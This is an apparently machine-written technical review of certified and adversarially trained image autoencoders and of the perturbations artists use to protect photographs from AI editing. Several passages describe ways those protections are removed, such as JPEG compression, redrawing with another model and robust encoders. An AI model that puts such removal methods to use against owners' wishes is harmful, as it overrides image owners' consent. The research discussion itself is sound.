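Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is very hard, so designers limit each layer instead. *LiST* (2026) explains that a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Barrett and colleagues give each of L layers a constant of M^(1/L), so the network's constant is at most M. With three layers and M = 5, each layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to 1.71.

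A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function. To keep the multiplication from stretching anything, Barrett and colleagues make W orthonormal, so that all its singular values are 1, and then multiply the result by M^(1/L). They do this with Björck orthonormalisation, which repeats the update

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Each pass turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Any value below 2 is at most 1 in size after one pass, so the Lipschitz limit holds well before the iteration converges. Further passes bring the layer closer to that limit. The update is differentiable, so training can adjust W through it. Barrett and colleagues used three passes for most of the training and 50 at the end.

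The activation function must not stretch its input either. ReLU satisfies this, but it sets many values to zero, which shrinks the gradient. An orthonormal layer cannot increase its weights to compensate. GroupSort avoids this shrinkage by dividing the values into small groups and sorting each group, which rearranges the values without changing their norm. GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, because sorting the pair (y, 0) puts the larger value, which is ReLU's output, in a known position.

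### How much the certified VAEs guarantee

Barrett and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their encoders and decoders were fully connected networks with three layers, and the codes had ten components. They did all the training on a 2017 laptop. With r = 8 and m = 0.5, the margins estimated with attacks were above the certified margins in every case, which is consistent with the certified margins being valid lower bounds.

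They plot the certified margins without listing the values, but the published formulas give them. The table assumes that both networks have the constant M, and takes the better of the two published bounds:

| M | Margin at ‖σ‖ = 0.06 | Typical change per MNIST pixel | Margin at ‖σ‖ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.2/255 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.0/255 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.5/255 | 0.026 |
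| 12 | 0.038 | 0.3/255 | none |

These guarantees are weak. Even for M = 5, the proof covers only changes of about two brightness steps per pixel, and with r = 8, most of a digit can still be lost.

Barrett and colleagues accept that the bounds may often be loose and think this may be unavoidable for a guarantee made before training, but some of the looseness looks avoidable. They treat the decoder's final sigmoid as having a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds ¼. Unless they rescaled its output, the decoder's constant is at most M/4, and the margin for M = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.06 rises from 0.24 to about 1.2.

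Multiplying a by b can also make the guarantee weaker than necessary, because the encoder and decoder may be steepest in different directions. In the earlier example with two directions, the encoder stretched by at most 4 and the decoder by at most 10, for a product of 40, but no perturbation changed the picture by more than ten times its size.

The constrained VAEs did better under actual attack than the certificates suggest. On MNIST, their estimated margins were larger on average than an ordinary VAE's for every Lipschitz constant tested, and the margins grew as the constant fell. In a targeted latent attack to turn a 7 into a 2, the model with M = 5 resisted better than the ordinary VAE at the same perturbation size, though both failed at larger perturbations. The ordinary VAEs used ReLU instead of GroupSort, so part of the difference could come from the activation function.

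Limiting the Lipschitz constants makes reconstructions worse. On the MNIST test set, the average log-likelihood of reconstructions fell as the estimated robustness margin rose. Barrett and colleagues found Lipschitz constants between about five and ten useful, because reconstructions were too poor below five and the models were only about as robust as ordinary VAEs above ten.

The Lipschitz limit also pushes codes apart. If a decoder with a Lipschitz constant of 5 is to reproduce two digits that differ by an L2 norm of 10, their codes must be at least 2 apart. In the constrained VAEs, the codes spread far beyond the prior, so codes drawn from the prior often landed in regions where the decoder hadn't been trained. Raising the KL weight β reduced this spread.

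### Whether encoder noise helps

Camuto and colleagues name encoder noise as one of the main sources of a VAE's robustness. Barrett and colleagues later found that this noise had little influence compared with the Lipschitz constants. The findings are compatible because the two groups varied the noise under different conditions.

In Camuto and colleagues' experiments, the networks could respond to the noise during training. As Cemgil and colleagues argued, noise in the codes encourages training to flatten the decoder. Camuto and Willetts (2021), in *Variational Autoencoders*, measured this effect by training small VAEs with a fixed σ and estimating the decoder's Lipschitz constant:

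| Data | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional test function | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| CelebA | 120,000 | 75,000 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,910 | 1,790 |

The drop on CIFAR10 is no larger than the variation between training runs, but a model with less noise than either of these models had a constant of 2,730. Adding noise to the input images had a similar effect on the encoder, whose constant on CIFAR10 fell from 850 to 470.

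Barrett and colleagues fixed the Lipschitz constants by design, so noise could not lower them further. Their noise was also much weaker, with a norm between 0.06 and 0.25 for the whole code. Camuto and colleagues added up to 1 to each of 20 components, giving a norm of up to about 4.5. Noise only reduces the certified margin. For M = 5, raising ‖σ‖ from 0.06 to 0.25 reduces the margin from 0.24 to 0.20, whereas doubling M to 10 with ‖σ‖ at 0.06 reduces it to 0.055.

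Camuto and colleagues' bound also falls as the noise σ rises if the networks stay fixed. For a one-component code, a linear decoder with a slope of 1, a Jacobian norm of 0.5 and r = 1, the bound is 1.99 at σ = 0.1, 1.69 at σ = 0.5 and 0.95 at σ = 1. Noise therefore helps mainly by shaping the networks during training. After training, it can still protect against small, isolated pockets of bad codes, because an attacker who aims at one will usually miss.

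Training with noise cannot replace a Lipschitz limit where someone needs a guarantee. As Camuto and Willetts acknowledge, their theorem gives a lower bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, but a certificate needs an upper bound. The constants they measured are also far too large for a useful guarantee. For CelebA at σ = 0.5, the encoder's constant was about 18,000. With a decoder constant of 120,000, a reconstruction limit of r = 8 would give a margin of 8/(120,000 × 18,000), or about four billionths, even without noise.

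### Certificates for larger autoencoders

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for an autoencoder the size of the SD-VAE. Network size is no longer the main obstacle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but these are classifiers. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz limits to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. This is closer to an image-to-image task, although the network only chooses among a few labels for each pixel.

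A Lipschitz constant of 1, which *LiST* describes as the usual choice in certified classifiers, is less restrictive when the output is a label. The classifier can shrink all its scores by the same factor and still choose the same label. A decoder has to return pixels at their actual brightness, so it can't shrink its output. The encoder could shrink its codes and the decoder could enlarge them again, but the product ab would stay the same.

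For large images, a useful certificate would need the product of the encoder's and decoder's Lipschitz constants to be close to 1, the smallest value that allows faithful reconstruction. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 256 × 256 colour image allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of 13.9. If the encoder and decoder both had a constant of 5, as in the most constrained MNIST model in the table, the certificate would guarantee only that the reconstruction changes by no more than 25 × 13.9, or about 350. Turning the whole image from black to white is a change of 443.

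Two other approaches avoid limiting the decoder. A vector-quantised autoencoder replaces each code vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so a small enough movement of the code changes nothing at all. *Lipschitz-Driven Noise Robustness in VQ-AE for High-Frequency Texture Repair* (2024) gives the largest safe perturbation as

(d − 2g)/(2L)

where d is the smallest distance between codebook entries, g is the largest distance from a training image's code to its nearest entry, and L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. With d = 1, g = 0.2 and L = 5, this is 0.06. A new image may lie further from its nearest entry than any training image did, in which case the formula doesn't cover it.

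*Center Smoothing* (2021) needs no Lipschitz constant. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns a result close to most of the outputs, then uses further samples to bound how far an attack could move that result. In tests on autoencoders, its bounds were tighter than those from an older formula that holds for all inputs, but the older formula is loose. At the ratio of attack size to noise in these tests, it allows an output with d values to change by up to 0.68√d, which for an MNIST image is 19, about twice the norm of a digit. The guarantee covers only the full sampling procedure, so a generator would have to run its autoencoder many times for each image.

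A system that uses only the code needs a certificate only for the encoder, which is less demanding. If a code has 4,096 components, each with a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset, the codes of two unrelated images are about 90 apart. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 13.9 could move the code by at most 13.9 if the encoder's Lipschitz constant were 1, and by at most about 70 if it were 5. Lee and colleagues instead harden the SD-VAE by adversarial training, and support their method with attack results rather than a proof.

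## Hardening the encoder of a trained image generator

Most of the defences described so far apply to VAEs that the defender trains from scratch. In a finished image generator, however, the denoiser has learned to work with the codes of one encoder, so replacing the autoencoder would normally mean retraining the denoiser. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the SD-VAE's decoder and fine-tune its trained encoder for a few hours on images perturbed to do as much harm as possible. They call the method smooth robust latent VAE (SRL-VAE).

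The encoder is a sensible component to harden first because attacks on latent diffusion models rely heavily on it. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes small experiments with DreamBooth, a way of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a few pictures of one subject. Projected gradient descent (PGD) altered the latent codes instead of the pixels, so the attack couldn't exploit the encoder. The altered codes decoded to pictures in an unexpected style, and the fine-tuned model generated very similar pictures. The attack had lost much of its effect, since the model had learned from its training examples without much trouble.

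### One update of the encoder

Write z_θ(x) for the code that the encoder in training gives to an image x, and z₀(x) for the code from the original encoder. For each batch of clean images, SRL-VAE does the following:

1. It runs PGD to find the perturbation that makes the decoded picture differ most from the clean image:

   maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L_rec(D(z_θ(x + δ)), x)

2. It encodes the clean image with both encoders and computes the originality loss L_orig, the distance between z_θ(x) and z₀(x).
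3. It changes the encoder's weights θ to reduce

   L_rec(D(z_θ(x + δ)), x) + λ·L_orig

L_rec is the sum of the pixel error and the perceptual error LPIPS, both of which are already in the SD-VAE's loss. The decoder D and the original encoder stay fixed. The target for a perturbed image is the clean image, so the encoder must learn to ignore δ.

As in a maximum damage attack, a perturbation counts as harmful here only if it changes the decoded image, but an editor's denoiser takes the code itself as input. A perturbation that moves the code in a direction with little effect on the decoder's output would add little to the encoder's training loss but might still spoil an edit. It isn't clear how many such directions the SD-VAE has, or how strongly denoisers respond to changes along them. The originality loss doesn't address this, because it compares only the codes of clean images.

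Lee and colleagues wrongly present SRL-VAE as the first adversarial training for VAEs. Cemgil and colleagues had already run PGD inside the training loop of their smooth encoder in 2020, and they say they took the idea from the adversarial training of classifiers. Their wording may have hidden the connection, since they promise robustness "without a costly supervised adversarial training procedure". Their method is still adversarial training, but it needs no class labels.

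In 2022, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues described the smooth encoder as adversarial training in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary* and proposed a less compute-intensive variant for deterministic autoencoders. They adapt the fast gradient sign method, which usually takes a single gradient step, and add a loss that keeps the codes of each clean and perturbed pair strongly correlated. They report more robustness and better generated pictures than earlier robust VAEs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. The claim that robustness need not reduce image quality is therefore not new either. Lee and colleagues add a new setting, a pretrained autoencoder that a large image generator already uses, and a training loss computed on the decoded pictures.

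### Budget, step size and pixel scale

SRL-VAE trains on 100,000 images in 5,000 updates of 20 images each, or one pass through the data. The budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. PGD takes ten steps of 0.02, and λ is 0.01. Training takes about seven hours on four A5000 GPUs, or roughly one GPU-second per image.

The steps are large for this budget. A pixel value that starts at zero and moves twice in the same direction would reach 0.04, so the projection stops it at 0.031 on the second step. The remaining eight steps can only move values back and forth between the two limits, and a full crossing takes four steps. This hardly matters if the loss is nearly linear in δ, because the worst perturbation then has every value at one of the limits. Where the loss is curved, steps this large can miss the worst perturbation. An attack on the finished encoder with smaller steps might find perturbations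 that the training never produced.

Lee and colleagues also don't state the pixel scale. The SD-VAE takes pixel values from −1 to 1, whereas a budget written as 8/255 usually refers to values from 0 to 1. On the encoder's scale, the 255 brightness steps span a range of 2, so a budget of 8/255 would let each value move by only four steps. The largest L2 norm of a perturbation to a 256 × 256 colour image, measured on the 0 to 1 scale, would then be 7.0 instead of 13.9. A protective perturbation that moves each value by up to 16 steps, as PhotoGuard's does if its limit is on the 0 to 1 scale, would be four times as large as any the encoder trained on, instead of twice.

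Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both scales. Lee and colleagues do not link to any code, and nobody appears to have published a replication since the paper came out in April 2025.

### Clean images and the missing control

The evidence that SRL-VAE improves fidelity comes mainly from reconstructions of COCO photographs. The rise in PSNR corresponds to about 16% less squared error, and FID fell by 10%, though LPIPS got slightly worse. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother latent space.

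A simpler explanation is that the gain might have come from extra training alone, since the hardened encoder had 5,000 more updates than the original. The original SD-VAE balanced pixel error against a discriminator, so further training on pixel and perceptual error would probably raise PSNR with or without an attack. A control encoder fine-tuned on clean images for the same 5,000 updates would separate the effect of extra training from that of adversarial training, but none of the tables includes one.

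Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders* gives a rough idea of what clean fine-tuning can do. The company fine-tuned the SD-VAE's decoder in two rounds, without any perturbations and without touching the encoder. The second round put more weight on squared error. Both groups tested on COCO:

| Model | PSNR | FID of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, original | 23.4 | 4.99 |
| Stability AI, after the first round | 23.8 | 4.42 |
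| Stability AI, after the second round | 24.5 | 4.70 |
| Lee and colleagues, original | 23.68 | 8.79 |
| Lee and colleagues, hardened encoder | 24.46 | 7.92 |

The two groups must have computed FID differently, since their starting values are far apart, but the relative changes are similar. Stability AI's first round lowered FID by 11%, and its two rounds together raised PSNR by 1.1, compared with 0.8 for SRL-VAE. Ordinary training can evidently produce gains of this size.

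Stability AI's training is only a rough substitute for a control without perturbations, because it trained the decoder rather than the encoder and its first round alone processed about 60 million images, 600 times as many as SRL-VAE used. Clean training for 5,000 updates might improve an encoder less, in which case the perturbations would account for some of SRL-VAE's gain.

The real control would omit PGD, which would cut the training time from seven hours to around 40 minutes. A second control could replace δ with random noise of the same size, to test whether the search for harmful directions matters. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on noisy images in much this way in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, though for a different purpose and with a loss on the codes.

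### Whether a trained denoiser accepts the new codes

Generating a picture from text alone doesn't use the encoder, so hardening it can't change the result. Editing could produce a mismatch, because the denoiser was trained only on codes from the original encoder. If the hardened encoder gives the same photograph a different code, the denoiser has to work with an unfamiliar input. Stability AI left the encoder unchanged to keep its autoencoder compatible with existing models. Changing the decoder affects how every picture is rendered but doesn't affect the denoiser.

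Lee and colleagues address the problem with the originality loss, which penalises the distance between new and old codes, but shifts of equal distance can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that every one of the 4,096 components of a code shifts by 0.1, in codes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. An editor mixes the code with noise in equal shares, which multiplies both by about 0.71. The shift in each component is then 0.07, which is small next to noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. Together, though, the 4,096 shifts move the code by 0.07 × √4,096 ≈ 4.5 in a single direction, along which the noise still has a standard deviation of only 0.71. If the shift is the same for every image, it acts like a colour cast or a change of contrast, and the added noise won't hide it. Irregular shifts of the same size look more like a little extra noise, which the denoiser has learned to remove.

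The distance between codes is therefore a useful but incomplete test of compatibility. A developer should also compare edits of clean images made with the old and new encoders, using the same prompts and noise. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) retrains an autoencoder for the opposite purpose, to make it react to protected images. Its fidelity loss is a broader safeguard because it compares both the codes and the reconstructions of clean images with those of the frozen original.

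If the codes drift too far, the developer can fine-tune the denoiser on them or train a new one. Lee and colleagues tested whether the hardened encoder's codes are suitable for this by training a diffusion transformer (DiT) on each encoder's codes for 10 epochs. The generated pictures had an FID of 91.54 with the original encoder and 91.27 with the hardened one.

The difference of 0.27 is too small to count as an improvement, since a new random seed could easily change the result by more. The test suggests that the new codes are not much harder to learn, at least at the beginning. It is weak evidence about finished models, because at 10 epochs and an FID of 91, both of Lee and colleagues' models were still far from producing good pictures. By comparison, *DiffusionBench* (2026) trained the same diffusion model on the codes of many autoencoders and got FIDs as low as 1.37, with the original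 SD-VAE among the weaker ones. Even after 80 epochs, according to the paper, the gaps between autoencoders mostly reflected how fast training converged, and would probably narrow with longer training.

### Poisoned data and protected photographs

Lee and colleagues tested robustness with existing attacks. For Nightshade, which poisons a generator's training data, they report fewer successful attacks with the hardened encoder, but they show the success rates only in a chart. For image editing, they protected 100 images with each of three tools, edited them, and measured the FID between these edits and the original generation results:

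| Protection | FID with the original encoder | FID with the hardened encoder | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.42 | 69% |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.50 | 59% |
| Glaze | 86.40 | 57.32 | 34% |

A hundred images are very few for an FID. The network that usually supplies the features returns 2,048 numbers per image, so the Gaussian fitted to them has a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million separate entries. A hundred images can vary in at most 99 directions, and the fitted Gaussian has zero variance in all the others. Another hundred images would vary in different directions, so the FID between the two sets would be well above zero even if both came from the same source.

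Comparing edits of the same photographs reduces this problem. If the protection had no effect and the editor used the same noise, each edit would match its counterpart exactly and the FID would be zero. The drop of more than 150 points for PhotoGuard is very probably real, but small differences and absolute values are much less reliable.

The three results with the hardened encoder are close together. PhotoGuard and Glaze differ by only 11 points, compared with 135 with the original encoder. The hardened encoder may have removed nearly all the effect of every tool, leaving roughly the FID between any two slightly different sets of 100 edits, or some damage may remain that happens to be similar for all three. Measuring the FID between two sets of edits of unprotected images, one made with each encoder, would help to distinguish these explanations.

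The larger weakness is that Lee and colleagues describe no attack computed against the hardened encoder. The test is fair for pictures already online, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who has the new weights. Suppose that the original encoder stretches one direction of the input fourfold and leaves another unchanged, and that hardening swaps the two stretch factors. The old perturbations would lose three quarters of their effect, but an attacker who downloads the new encoder could do as much harm as before.

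Adversarial training should do better than a swap, because PGD searches for the currently most sensitive direction at every update. Running PGD on the finished encoder for a few minutes could begin to show how much better. Without that result, the table shows only that SRL-VAE works against three existing tools, and a photographer who adapts a tool to the new encoder may regain some or all of the protection.

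A newer perturbation might also avoid the hardening altogether. In Camuto and colleagues' small VAEs, adversarial inputs did most of their damage through the encoder's mean. *VOID* (2026) reports that in five VAE encoders the variance output is far more sensitive than the mean, and its perturbation exploits this.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Encoders like the SD-VAE's return the logarithm of the variance, which is about −14.5 at σ = 0.0007 and −1.4 at σ = 0.5. A small rise from −14.5 has almost no effect on the code, so it contributes little to a gradient computed at the clean image, but the effect grows exponentially as the log-variance rises. Hardening an encoder only through its mean code would not have directly constrained this output.

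### What the originality loss costs

Lee and colleagues also trained an encoder without the originality loss:

| Encoder | PSNR | FID of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 | 8.79 |
| Hardened, λ = 0.01 | 24.46 | 7.92 |
| Hardened, no originality loss | 26.55 | 15.46 |

Without the loss, the squared error is only about half that of the original encoder, yet the FID is nearly twice as high. Blur could explain both. Suppose the encoder can't separate the details of a fine texture from the perturbation. If the decoder draws a sharp texture unrelated to the real one, with the same variance v, the squared error is 2v, whereas a flat grey area gives an error of only v. Blurring thus halves the error, which raises PSNR by about 3 dB, but makes the picture look less like a photograph. Similarly, when Stability AI put more emphasis on squared error in its second round of training, PSNR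 rose from 23.8 to 24.5 while FID worsened from 4.42 to 4.70, and the company describes the outputs as somewhat smoother.

In the ablation, adversarial training improved fidelity only when the originality loss held the encoder near its starting point. Without that loss, it made the reconstructions considerably less realistic by FID, much as people had feared.

That term reduces robustness. When Lee and colleagues lowered λ from 0.01 to 0.001, the encoder resisted PhotoGuard better. Matching the original codes and resisting attacks must conflict at some point. For example, two neighbouring frames of a video may differ by less than the attacker's budget, yet the original encoder might give them codes 10 apart. If the new encoder reproduces each code to within 1, its own codes for the two frames are still at least 8 apart. An attacker can turn one frame into the other without exceeding the budget,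 so the new encoder has kept most of the weakness. Pairs this close are rare among ordinary photographs, but a network that has to match the old codes on every clean image will tend to keep some of the old sensitivity for inputs that lie between those images too.

The weight λ therefore sets the trade-off between robustness and fidelity, and 0.01 favours fidelity. The operators of a service that accepts pictures from strangers might prefer 0.001 if sabotage is their main concern and their denoiser still handles the codes.

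### Matching codes instead of pictures

Other researchers have hardened pretrained encoders with a loss on the codes alone. They build on FARE, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024 for CLIP's image encoder. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, applied it to tokenizers, which are vector-quantised autoencoders and so round each code vector to a codebook entry. They leave the codebook and the decoder as they are and train only the encoder:

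minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖z_θ(x + δ) − z₀(x)‖²

Here z is the code before rounding. The formula needs no separate originality loss. Since δ = 0 is within the budget, the maximum is at least ‖z_θ(x) − z₀(x)‖², so reducing it also keeps the clean codes close to the original ones.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained for one pass over ImageNet, with ten steps of an improved PGD per image. They then attacked the finished systems end to end, through the hardened encoder, the classifier or retrieval model that uses it, and the rounding step. FuseLIP is a model that embeds images and text together and uses the tokenizer TiTok, while UniTok is a tokenizer that can classify images itself. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, and the attacks have a budget of 4/255:

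| Training budget | FuseLIP, clean | FuseLIP, attacked | UniTok, clean | UniTok, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 77.3 | 0.6 | 84.1 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 74.6 | 27.0 | 82.4 | 36.0 |
| 8/255 | 72.2 | 38.3 | 77.8 | 50.1 |
| 12/255 | 68.1 | 40.0 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| 16/255 | 63.5 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 49.3 |

SRL-VAE lacks this kind of test, which gives some reason to expect that adversarial fine-tuning of an encoder produces real robustness. The fine-tuning also produces the familiar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, controlled here by the training budget, as it is by λ for Lee and colleagues. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered FuseLIP's clean accuracy by almost nine points and raised its accuracy under attack by about two, while UniTok became less accurate both on clean inputs and under attack.

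The results don't transfer directly to the SD-VAE because it lacks a tokenizer's rounding step, which can completely remove a small error in the code. Classification accuracy is also a poor measure of how well images are reconstructed. Attacks on the unhardened tokenizers TiTok and FlexTok were about equally effective against classifiers, but when Bhagwatkar and colleagues decoded the attacked images, TiTok's reconstructions were badly distorted while FlexTok's still showed clearly recognisable subjects.

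For an image editor, matching codes would close the gap left by SRL-VAE's picture-based loss, because it penalises any movement of the code, even one that doesn't change the decoder's output. The drawback is that the encoder would also be trained to suppress movements that may have no effect. The two losses could be combined, and it would be useful to compare them on the SD-VAE with equal training compute. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) combines two code losses for a robot's vision encoder. One pulls the codes of images containing an adversarial patch towards the original clean codes, and the other, which resembles the originality loss, holds the clean codes in place.

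Studies differ on how much the choice of training images matters. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained only on ImageNet and found that the robustness carried over to other datasets and tasks. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies the same method to world models, which predict how an environment will change so that an agent can plan. It found that a generic collection such as ImageNet was not enough and that training on images from the task itself was important. An image-editing model receives paintings, screenshots and scanned drawings as well as photographs, so a developer who hardens its encoder on one kind of picture should also test it against attacks on the other kinds.

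## What a robust encoder does to protected images

Lee and colleagues and *VOID*, a protection method from June 2026, both use FID to score what a generator makes of protected photographs. Lee and colleagues count a low FID as success because it means the perturbation didn't affect the edit, while VOID's developers want a high FID because it means the perturbation spoiled the result. Lee and colleagues also call Nightshade a malicious attack on training data, whereas VOID's developers list it among 24 defences against imitation. An encoder cannot tell attack from defence, because it receives only pixels, which don't show whether the owner agreed to the picture's use.

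### What owners and developers want

Image owners worry that someone could copy a face or a style from a handful of pictures. Commercial services can refuse such requests, but *VOID* points out that many people run open models on their own computers, where they can switch off the safety checks.

Developers of protection tools claim different levels of protection. The title of the PhotoGuard paper mentions only "raising the cost" of malicious editing. VOID's abstract claims that its method "thwarts any unauthorized mimicry", but in the ethics section the developers say that the protection isn't absolute, that future attacks may weaken it, and that it should complement consent rules and platform safeguards.

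Developers want captions that match their training images and an editor that works on whatever a user uploads. Lee and colleagues argue that cleaning a large dataset is impractical because nobody knows which images are poisoned, so all of them would need treatment. A hardened encoder adds no running time. They tested the encoder by fine-tuning a diffusion model on 10,000 images, some of them altered with Nightshade. Few attacks succeeded, even when the perturbations were almost twice as large as those used to train the encoder.

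Image protections can affect people who have done nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that the "attacker" in their study could be an ordinary user with an ordinary editing tool. For example, a magazine that has bought the right to retouch a protected portrait would also get a spoiled result. VOID's developers acknowledge that widespread protection could raise filtering costs and interfere with legitimate uses of data.

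The harm to other users depends on the tool. Nightshade affects everyone who asks the model for the poisoned concept. In tests by VOID's developers, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on protected pictures mostly damaged its images of the protected subject. FID rose from 24 to 415 for prompts about that subject, from 20 to 37 for similar subjects, and hardly at all for unrelated ones. A developer with no right to the pictures would therefore end up with a model that fails to learn the subject, as the owner intended, but is otherwise little affected.

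A developer could use a robust encoder and still respect owners' wishes by leaving their pictures out of the training set. But a perturbation communicates those wishes poorly, because it contains no readable request and a robust encoder removes its effect without anyone noticing it was there.

### How well protections last

Zhao and colleagues report that Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), found that simple image processing could weaken protections such as Glaze and Mist. People trying to remove a protection have the advantage because they act after it has been applied, just as Carlini and Tramèr had the advantage when they broke existing classifier defences.

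In March 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested six protections on 42 images, each with ten editing prompts and five masks that mark the area to repaint, or 2,100 edits in total. They computed all the perturbations against the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared each edit of a protected image with the same edit of the clean image, using the same random seed.

One of their methods, VAE-Trans, retrains the encoder to give a noisy image the code that the original encoder gives the clean one. Its training uses ordinary random noise and involves no attacks or protected pictures. The table shows the FID between edits of protected and clean images at two perturbation budgets:

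| Protection | 16/255, original encoder | 16/255, VAE-Trans | 8/255, original encoder | 8/255, VAE-Trans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 33.7 | 43.0 | 26.2 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 26.5 |
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| None | 0 | 26.7 | 0 | 26.7 |

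The last row gives the baseline for the others. Even without protection, VAE-Trans changes the edits enough to give an FID of 26.7. At the smaller budget, all six protections score between 25.2 and 27.5, so they no longer make a clear difference. At the larger budget, PhotoGuard, Mist and especially AdvDM still have some effect.

An FID of 26.7 on clean images is also a considerable drawback. Different edits aren't necessarily worse, but a model trained to predict human preferences rated these slightly lower, at −0.04 compared with 0.11 for the original encoder. The cause of the difference is less clear, because Zhao and colleagues describe VAE-Trans both as a replacement for the editor's encoder and as a way to produce a cleaned picture, which the editor then encodes again. If VAE-Trans replaces the encoder, the difference would come from the new codes, the kind of mismatch that SRL-VAE's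 originality loss is meant to limit. If it produces a cleaned picture, some of the difference would come from the extra pass through the autoencoder.

The results for VAE-Trans show that many existing perturbations depend closely on one particular encoder, and that even an encoder without adversarial training can remove much of their effect. They don't show that the VAE-Trans encoder is robust, since nobody recomputed the protections against it.

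Ordinary handling of pictures, such as a website compressing uploads, can also remove much of their protection. Zhao and colleagues tested textual inversion, a method that teaches a model a new word for an artist's style, using seven works by each of three artists. CLIP assigned the right genre to 99.7% of pictures generated from unprotected works, but to only 0.7% of those generated from works protected with Mist. Compressing the protected works as JPEGs raised the latter figure to 90.3%.

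The study's most effective method for removing protection redraws the picture with a different image model. At the larger budget, it reduced the FID for AdvPaint from 78.8 to 21.1, close to the 19.3 for unprotected images treated the same way. Anyone who receives such a clean copy can edit it with any tool, so a protection that stops most people may still fail if one person removes it and shares the result.

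Protections may also fail when a user chooses another editor. Zhao and colleagues tried protected pictures in Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report edits comparable to those of clean images in all five, though they give examples rather than scores. Protections can still disrupt the newer designs if they are made for them. When the researchers recomputed PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM for Step1X-Edit, edits of the protected images had FIDs of 118 to 126. The main difficulty is that an image's owner doesn't know which editor a stranger will use.

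### Protection through the variance

*VOID* attributes the weakness of older protections partly to their reliance on the encoder's mean. Its own perturbation tries to make the code so noisy that the generator can't recover the picture:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: w·Σσ(x + δ) − S(x + δ)

The first term adds up the encoder's standard deviations over all components of the code. S measures how much the difference between the denoiser's noise predictions with and without a prompt varies from place to place. Generators amplify this difference to make a picture follow its prompt, so reducing S weakens the prompt's influence. The weight w is 10 and the budget is 8/255. VOID changes only the half of the pixels where a viewer is least likely to notice.

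The variance term accounts for most of the perturbation's effect. Alone, and without the restriction to less visible pixels, it gave an average FID of 366. Adding S lowered this to 350 but made the perturbation work better on other models, raising the FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 366 to 385.

In the main comparison, over five datasets and six ways of imitating pictures, the complete VOID method had an average FID of 365. The next best protection, Smooth, reached 113, followed by Glaze at 94, PhotoGuard at 28 and random noise at 14. Such rankings depend heavily on the set-up, since PhotoGuard did far more damage than Mist or Glaze in Lee and colleagues' editing test. In the VOID comparison, PhotoGuard was run at half its usual budget, using the version that computes gradients through the whole editor, and was tested with strong edits that add a lot of noise.

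Strong edits weaken older protections because the editor scales down the code before adding noise. At the strength used in VOID's main tests, the code shrinks to about a fifth of its original size. This scaling shrinks the picture's own signal by the same factor as the protective signal, which the VOID paper describes as being washed out. When an edit discards nearly all of the source image, a protection has little effect partly because little of the image remains to be protected.

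If the perturbation raises σ to ten times the code's normal standard deviation, then even after scaling, the extra noise is about twice as strong as the noise the denoiser is trained to remove at that point. The denoiser therefore leaves much of the excess in place, which would explain why VOID's results on Stable Diffusion often look like pure noise.

VOID's protection is weaker on newer models. A perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave an FID of 105 on FLUX.1 Kontext and 87 on FLUX.2 Klein, compared with about 300 for editing on the original model. The outputs had distorted shapes and colours but weren't pure noise. VOID still did much better than ACE, another protection method, which had an FID of 7 on FLUX.2 Klein, lower than the 11 for random noise.

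VOID's developers also tested it against countermeasures, including an improved purification method from Hönig and colleagues. They report that VOID outperformed the two strongest older protections under every countermeasure. In edits that add noise to the source and then denoise it, the most effective countermeasure reduced VOID's FID from 299 to 113, about the same as Smooth's FID with no countermeasure.

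However, this part of the evaluation needs checking. After noise is added, all six scores for the older protections are exactly 10.00 below their untreated scores, and some values are identical to two decimal places under different countermeasures. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to show this pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. The paper's code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

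### How sensitive the mean and variance are

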